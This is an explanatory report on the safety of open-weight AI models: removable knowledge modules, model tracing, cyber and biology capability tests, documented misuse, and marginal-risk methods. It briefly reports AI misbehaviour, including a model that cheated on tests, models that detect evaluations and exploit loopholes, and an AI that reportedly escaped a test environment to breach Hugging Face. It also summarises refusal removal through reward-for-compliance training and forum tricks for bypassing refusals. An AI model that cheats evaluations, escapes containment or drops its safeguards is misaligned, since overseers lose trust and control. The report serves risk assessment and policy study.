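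Each layer of a language model contains a large block of weights called an MLP. GRAM adds several small blocks beside it, one for each sensitive subject. Each layer adds the outputs of any small blocks that are switched on to the main block's output. When the model trains on virology, the main block and the virology block both process the text. The virology block always learns from it, but the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On ordinary text, the main model learns as usual, sometimes with one of the small blocks switched on so that it learns to work with or without them. After training, the developer can switch a small block off or delete it.

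The researchers tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. With 800 million parameters, one GRAM model performed about as well as five separately filtered models, for a fifth of the training cost. It also coped better with missing labels. When the researchers labelled only half the data, the filtered models learned about the forbidden subjects from the unlabelled half, and predicted text on them as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through its training. GRAM did only as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through. The researchers think that once a small block has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. This could be very useful, since no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

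For an open release, the developer could delete the virology block before publishing and keep the complete model for vetted users. An attacker would then have to teach the published model virology, much as they would with a filtered model. In experiments, the GRAM models resisted this retraining about as well as filtered models and much better than models treated with unlearning. But the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to restore some of the ability.

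The cybersecurity result is weaker than it looks. The cybersecurity block learned from research papers, while the main model trained on large amounts of ordinary code. The researchers measured how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether it could break into computer systems. A model could predict that text badly and still be quite good at hacking. The researchers acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

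### Tracing altered copies

If a safeguard fails, it would still help to know which model someone altered. A developer can watermark a model by hiding a pattern in its weights, or fingerprint it by training it to give an unusual response to a secret prompt. A separate program can also watermark text as the model produces it, but this is less useful once weights are released because anyone running the model can leave that program out. Watermarks in the weights last longer, but current ones can become undetectable after people fine-tune the model, merge it with another or round its weights to save memory.

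Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to estimate whether one descends from the other, without needing a watermark. Comparing one pair takes little computation. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping how all the models on a site like Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and the methods work poorly on models that have several parents or that learned from another model's outputs. A site could use such tools to find altered copies of a model it had removed, and a developer could use them to enforce a licence, but they don't help with a copy that a criminal keeps on their own computer.

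### The distance to the frontier

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, from choosing training data to tracking models after release. Some concern methods that barely work so far. One is to teach a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures instead of leaving it ignorant of them. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with rewritten biology papers, and the models often scored higher on the test afterwards, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject. Another is to publish most of a model and keep a few layers on the developer's servers. This slows the model down and may fail if attackers can reconstruct the missing layers. A third is for developers to prove mathematically that they left certain data out, so that outsiders can verify the filtering. These proofs currently take far too much computing power for a large model.

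Other problems are about testing. Nobody knows which attacks a developer must try before calling a model safe enough to publish, or which attacks are redundant. There is also no affordable way to test the thousands of altered models that people upload.

The largest problem may be the size of the models tested. Suppression during training has been tested on models of up to about 1 billion parameters, GRAM on up to 5 billion, and the *Deep Ignorance* filter on up to 6.9 billion. Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of the largest of these. Hossain and colleagues have tested refusals on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Filtering is the only lasting safeguard in regular use on leading models. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers do some basic filtering, but the developers have not published enough detail for anyone to tell how well it works.

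Filtering, suppression and GRAM all separated the unwanted subject from the rest more sharply as the models grew, which gives some reason for optimism. But larger models may also learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, and they may be better at using text that someone gives them. Small experiments cannot settle this, and mistakes in a large one are expensive. A developer may not find out that its filter failed until the end of a training run, and would then have to fix the filter and train the model again from the beginning.

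## Cyber and biological misuse, and whether open models help defenders more

Removing an open-weight model's refusals leaves its abilities intact, so the danger of a release depends on how strong those abilities are. Government testers have measured hacking ability fairly well, but the evidence on biology is thinner and harder to interpret. In both areas, people disagree about whether publishing a capable model helps attackers or defenders more.

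### The lag in hacking

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. AISI gave two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in programs. Eighteen of the tasks need only a technical background, and eight normally take someone with ten years in security.

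The institute then looked for closed models with similar success rates and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps in sequence and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, starting with access to the network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalled because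 it couldn't break into the next machine or because it lost track of a long plan.

Together, the two tests give a lag of 4 to 7 months. The institute's earlier, unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 gave a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could try V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5. Where failed attempts go unnoticed, the extra attempts would partly make up for V4-Pro being weaker.

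Kimi K3 did better than either. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

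The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test built on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model is told about a flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Arbitrary code execution, the worst outcome for a victim, lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. K3 still scored 32 per cent because the test gives credit for earlier stages, such as making the program crash.

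"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than most real networks. Nobody is defending it, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and its designers built in a route for the attacker. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access.

In another respect, the comparison understates what K3 offers an attacker. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal using the public version of a closed model might be refused or banned long before step 28, so the best open model may be the most useful one available to them.

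### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the company's own scores, published in its model description, *GLM-5.3*, the model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, slightly above two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). It trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4, more than twice GLM-5.2's 24.4, while the two closed models scored 78.0 and 76.5. On ExploitGym, it completed 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

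Z.ai's ExploitBench figures for older models are close to the official ones, although companies have an interest in reporting flattering scores. Z.ai gave Kimi K3 32.2, and the two institutes gave it 32. For GLM-5.2, the Kimi assessment reported 24 and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported 21.4, both slightly below Z.ai's figure. Z.ai discloses that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training. Somebody with GLM-5.2's weights, enough chips and enough skill could in principle have made similar progress without waiting for Z.ai.

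Other testers have since confirmed the improvement. On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). On 30 October, Japan's AI safety institute published an evaluation that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

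The security company Irregular tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In a separate test, Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code the model remembered from training helped in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so high scores on well-known code probably overstate how well any of these models would do on code that wasn't in their training data.

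### Checking the lag against the April models

Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, public benchmarks support this for Mythos Preview, which was a major advance in building attacks. If open models still lagged by 4 to 7 months, they would match the April models between August and November 2026, or between October 2026 and February 2027 at the older lag of 6 to 10 months.

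An open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, reached roughly that level on ExploitBench at the start of the earlier window. It scored 54.4, while CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 40.7 and Mythos Preview at 57.2. Z.ai was due to publish the model's weights at the end of August. In an analysis published through Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues also compare GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks without human help.

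The results on the simulated network are less clear, because whether Kimi K3 was early or still behind depends on whether one success counts. GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. K3 completed "The Last Ones" in July, a month before the window opened, but in only one of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview had already completed it in six of ten by May, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

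The research group Epoch AI combines many hacking benchmarks into one index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier on that index. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described this in *The Epoch Brief* as the gap between the best open model "today" and the closed models of 6 to 7 months before. Counting back from October gives late March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. Counting back from August, when GLM-5.3 was announced, gives January or February, before the jump. The prediction had therefore come true by the first count but not yet by the second.

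The evidence that open models caught up on schedule is therefore good for building attacks and weaker for long attacks on whole networks. AISI warned in advance against relying on such forecasts, writing that its result "is not predictive" of whether open models would repeat the jumps of April. One fairly successful prediction doesn't show that the lag will stay the same. It could grow if developers left hacking skills out of their models or stopped publishing weights. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the model's early scores suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at building attacks.

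A lag measured in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. When GLM-5.3 approached the April models on ExploitBench, the newest closed models were already more than 20 points ahead of it. Lags differ between subjects too, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier in general ability on 3 December. AISI cautions that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities, so open models may not be 4 to 7 months behind in biology.

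### Whether models help novices in biology

The most direct early test of an open model was a hackathon that Gopal and colleagues (2023) described in *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* Participants posed as people who wanted to obtain a dangerous virus and questioned two versions of Llama 2, the ordinary one and one that the researchers had fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The ordinary version mostly refused, while the altered one gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed. The exercise had no comparison group with only a search engine, so it could not show how much the model had added.

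Later studies included a comparison group that used only the internet. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan an attack over several weeks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Experts who graded the plans found no significant difference in how workable they were. OpenAI ran a similar trial that year with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Accuracy scores were higher with access to GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

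Models then improved a great deal. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a small trial in which people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high on planning how to acquire a biological weapon as people with only the internet. The result was one reason the company put stronger protections around the model. Bengio and colleagues record that several other companies also added safeguards to new models in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

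Two larger trials from early 2026 seem to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al.) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al.) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory on a series of tasks resembling work with viruses. Only 5.2 per cent of those with language models (about four people) completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone (about five).

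The most likely explanation is that models are better at providing information than practical skill. A novice can read correct instructions and still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that a step has gone wrong. In the laboratory trial, the group with language models still did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Their uncertainty range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the model made success less likely, to 2.62.

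Small advantages could compound over a long project. If someone had to succeed at five such tasks in a row and the model helped equally with each, the estimate of 1.4 would become 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. The bottom of the range would become 0.2 and the top more than 120. Real tasks are not this independent, and the completion rates showed no such gain, but a range this wide shows that a study of 153 people can settle little about a rare and severe risk.

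Official tests of open models have measured how willing the models are to answer more than what effect their answers have. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and found that it answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail, but not for correctness. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI also judged that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in biology.

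The trials with human participants used models from 2025 or earlier, and several open models have since surpassed those models in general ability. A trial of novices also cannot show how much a model would help someone with a biology degree and a year to practise. That person may be more worrying because they already have some of the manual skill that the novices lacked.

### Misuse that people have documented

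The clearest case of harm from open models is child sexual abuse imagery. Offenders were already using Stable Diffusion to make it in 2023, in breach of the model's licence. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children and sending some to a teenage boy. The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 1,286 AI-made abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024. Its analysts reported that offenders were fine-tuning freely available models on real abuse material, which a closed service would not knowingly allow.

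Closed models have produced abuse imagery as well. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. A closed model with weak safeguards and millions of users can do great harm quickly. But X was able to restrict the tool within weeks, after governments complained, whereas the developers of Stable Diffusion cannot restrict the copies that offenders already have.

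Hackers have also used both open and closed models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware, since named LameHug, that used an open Qwen model to generate commands and then ran them on the victim's computer. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. The malware reached Qwen through a hosted service instead of running it locally, so the host could have cut off its access.

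That autumn Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, calls this the first large campaign run almost entirely by AI.

Misuse of closed models is easier to detect, so a count of such cases doesn't show that closed models are more dangerous. Anthropic discovered the campaign because it could see how people were using Claude, then closed the accounts and published what it had learned. Researchers learn about the misuse of GLM-5.2 on rented machines mainly when the criminals talk about it or leave traces.

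A week after GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Sometimes they only had to tell the model that they wanted to protect a company. But Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-written malware found in real attacks was not very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use these models on a large scale.

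In September 2026, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) still reported no rise in attacks using previously unknown flaws. Sanabria suspects that criminals don't need new flaws while so many organisations leave old ones unrepaired. In late October, however, so many critical flaws became public that security people named the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) asks whether he had underrated the danger. More disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding more flaws, so the increase alone is not evidence of harm from open models.

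### When publication helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research prevents more misuse than it causes. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. How much it helps defenders depends on how many more people will look for a solution once the problem is public, whether a good solution exists, and how much it costs to get it to everyone who needs it.

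Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders by these criteria. Attackers may already know about the flaw, publication embarrasses the maker into fixing it, and the fix is very easy to copy. Security researchers have therefore long published the flaws they find, usually after giving the maker time to respond. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing about research papers, warned against carrying this habit over to AI, where misuse often exploits weaknesses in people and institutions that no patch can fix. Publishing weights helps attackers more than publishing a paper does, because a capable model also does much of the work of applying the knowledge.

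Defenders gain something from open models. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that such tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not just to the partners of a few American companies. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that attackers now have a strong open model they can use unseen, while Anthropic's access rules keep most defenders from using its best model.

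The July attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the industry letter's claim that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help. According to Booz Allen, the intruder was an AI model that had escaped from a test environment. The Next Web attributes the breach to OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

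The Hugging Face case shows that refusals can hinder defenders, but open weights are not the only remedy. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview without publishing its weights, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Such a programme gives defenders a head start that they would not have if everyone got the model at once. But it helps only the defenders the company selects, which may leave out a small team with an urgent problem.

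A head start also has to be long enough for fixes to reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the days between Mozilla publishing a fix to the code of its Firefox browser and users receiving it. In that period, anyone can read the fix and work out what was wrong. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours with the public information, and it built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on the whole project. Similar attempts on Chrome failed.

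The researchers do not claim to know how open models will change the balance between attack and defence, but their experiment shows that a published repair can help the attacker first. They advise software makers to keep repairs private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. Mozilla and Google can do this, but other organisations are much slower. In March 2017, Microsoft released a repair for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack. Two months later, the attack disrupted hospitals across England that had not installed the update.

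Vaccines are much harder to distribute than software updates. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in Britain and the United States that December, after trials on tens of thousands of people, and by the end of 2021 only about half the world's population had received a full course. An AI model that designed a vaccine in an hour would have saved a few days out of nearly two years. The rest went on testing, manufacturing and giving people injections. Making the model's weights public would do little to speed up these steps, and an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval or a factory for billions of doses.

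Dario Amodei makes much the same argument in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He worries that capable models could let people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. He agrees with much of the industry letter but does not accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Some industry figures had accused Anthropic of wanting open models banned to protect its business, but Amodei says the company has never asked for a ban. He calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and points out that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals.

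This position suits Anthropic's business, but the argument about biology is still strong because it rests on how long vaccines take, not on trust in the company. It is weaker in assuming that models can already give an attacker most of what is needed, or soon will. The laboratory trial did not show this for the models of 2025. In software, the letter's signatories have the better case where developers can fix flaws and deliver updates within days, but a weaker one for hospitals running old machines.

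Amodei wants mandatory testing before release to settle such questions for both open and closed models. Tests can show whether a model could build an attack on a browser or guide a novice through laboratory work. But the balance between attack and defence also depends on how quickly hospitals install updates and how soon factories could produce a vaccine, which tests of a model cannot measure.

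## Measuring the risk that one release adds

Someone planning an attack can already search the web, pay for a closed model or download an older open one. Testing a new open-weight model in isolation therefore can't show how much harm its release would add. The developer has to compare what would happen if it published the weights with what would happen if it didn't, and the result depends heavily on what it assumes about the second case.

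### Expected harm with and without the release

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between two amounts of expected harm:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible harms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain cyberattack would cost its victims $50 million, and a release raises the chance of a successful attack next year from 4 to 5 per cent. Expected harm rises from $2 million to $2.5 million, so the marginal risk is $500,000. Marginal risk can be negative if the model helps defenders more than attackers.

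The baseline is the expected harm without the release. It has to account for everything attackers could use anyway, including search engines, closed models (to the extent that people can get past their safeguards), open models already in circulation, and copies of those models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Leaving any of these out overstates the risk that the release adds.

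The increase also needs to be stated in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 per cent more deaths from shark attacks.

Developers don't agree on a baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four possibilities: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The same model could look risky compared with the technology of 2023 but harmless compared with a model that a competitor released last week.

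### Six steps and two kinds of misuse

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the comparison into a six-step procedure and applied it to cases including sexual images made of real people without their consent.

The assessor first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. For these images, the culprits are mostly individuals or online groups, and the victims are people they know or celebrities. Second, the assessor describes the risk that exists without open models. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Third, the assessor lists existing defences, such as a non-profit that coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.

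The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. In this case the evidence was strong. People were fine-tuning open models to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared such a model, others could use it with little skill. The fifth step is to judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues thought nobody could stop image models spreading, because many ran on a phone or laptop. But they thought authorities and platforms could act against models made for this purpose and against the images themselves. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions and uncertainties, such as the possibility that offenders might move to encrypted services. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk.

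The researchers reached a different conclusion about automated searches for software flaws, rating the added risk as low. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools first, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for it. The rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete, including the 2023 hackathon with Llama 2. They concluded that these studies could not show an increase in risk, not that the risks were small.

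The conclusion about images has held up, but the one about software flaws is out of date, because attackers can now run GLM-5.3 as freely as defenders can. In biology, researchers have since run trials with proper comparison groups, though the results conflict. Testing has also become harder, because models now more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers could miss dangerous abilities as a result.

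The procedure properly accounts for defences outside the model. AI Frontiers argues that people fixated on model safeguards overlook the security companies that repair flaws and the suppliers who control the ingredients of weapons, and that the resulting precautions burden open developers most. But the six steps don't settle whether to release a model, because they leave out the benefits of release, what is lost by withholding the model, and any harm nobody has thought of yet.

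### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers studied what a capable attacker could make the model do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could continue training a finished model but could not build such a model from scratch.

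The researchers then trained the model as an attacker would, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.

For biology, the researchers then trained gpt-oss to search the web and to solve problems from expert datasets. For some of these problems, another OpenAI model, o3, inserted errors into laboratory procedures for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The model had a browser for these too, so the researchers blocked websites that gave away the solutions.

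They compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking), the closed o3 and, in biology, human experts. The altered gpt-oss beat the experts' score on long written questions about making biological threats, but the other open models did about as well. The altered model scored below o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. Every model was worse than the experts at finding errors in published laboratory procedures. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

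The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. The model had not been refusing these tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. It still scored below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. An attacker could keep trying, but the researchers estimated that solving 75 per cent of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. That might be practical for someone searching code in private, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

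OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons why the release was acceptable. First, even the altered model stayed below the company's "High" level, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Second, existing open models came close to matching the altered model on most biology tests, so the release would not make open models significantly more capable.

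### Whether the reasoning holds up

OpenAI was right to test an altered model. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the written questions about biological threats only because it refused to answer them.

The researchers did not give the other open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, which probably exaggerates its lead and so errs on the side of caution. A more serious weakness is that they compared scores test by test, and no single rival matched gpt-oss on every test. On a test built from unpublished laboratory procedures, gpt-oss clearly beat all three rivals, with or without the harmful training. That test comes closest to measuring the practical skill that novices lack, so it arguably deserves more weight than the others. Gpt-oss is also easier to run than its rivals, since it fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters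 and needs several GPUs. Wallace and colleagues accept that ease of use could affect the risk, but they counted only test scores.

The timing of the comparison also mattered. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally stronger. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work, and gpt-oss no longer stood out once they were included. The same weights would have looked riskier a few weeks earlier. This is a correct use of marginal risk if the newer models could do the same things, but the release became easier to justify without the model becoming any safer. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call the standard a "moving target" and object that OpenAI applied its own internal rules without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released similarly capable models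 without presenting comparable tests.

METR (2025), an outside research group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed OpenAI's methods under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI would not say what counts as "High". The company said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. This matters because o3 was already close to "High". It had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but the one on errors in published procedures. If that test kept o3 below the threshold, the claim that gpt-oss was safe because it was weaker than o3 also depended heavily on that test.

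The case for releasing gpt-oss was still reasonably good, and it was stronger on hacking risks than on biological ones. It doesn't automatically apply to the much more capable open models of 2026.

### Five small increases

Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could raise risk to a dangerous level without any single release causing a clear jump. In the illustrative numbers below, risk starts at 100 and each of five releases adds 10 per cent to the previous level.

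| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 110 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 121 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 133 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 146 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open releases only against earlier ones. If five developers in turn each released a model that raised the risk by 10 per cent over the previous release, each could truthfully report a 10 per cent increase, but the risk to everyone else would have grown by 61 per cent (1.1⁵ = 1.61).

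A fixed baseline would show this growth. The fifth developer in the table would have to report 61 per cent if it measured from the original level. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline such as the technology of 2023 with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Estimating a fixed baseline is laborious but possible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement to estimate the risk in a world without language models, and then estimates how much the models add.

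A cap on total risk would go further. A cap of 130 would allow the first two releases in the table but block the third. But someone would have to measure the total and bind every developer to the cap. Williams and colleagues note that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare.

A fixed baseline also can't replace the marginal comparison. If the fifth developer withholds its model, risk stays at 146 rather than returning to 100, so withholding prevents an increase of 15, however high the total already is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others carry on, and a moving one allows "risk creep". Reporting the increase from both baselines would avoid hiding either problem.

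Some critics reject the marginal comparison itself. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering everyone's lives, and that developers should coordinate to build no such models. This is a fair criticism of an industry that treats the comparison as permission to release, but it doesn't help a single developer work out what withholding its own model would achieve.

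### Rivals' reactions and closed models' refusals

The baseline is partly a forecast, because the developer has to guess what others would do if it kept its weights private. Suppose a model would cause $12 million of harm a year, and a rival will publish an equally capable one in three months. The release then adds only about $3 million of harm. But it might also push the rival to publish a stronger model sooner than planned, which would add harm that no test of the first model could reveal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that relying on such forecasts could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to.

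Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies had safety policies indicating that they took competitors' models into account. OpenAI's policy allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer. Under a policy like this, an open release could also weaken the safeguards on closed models.

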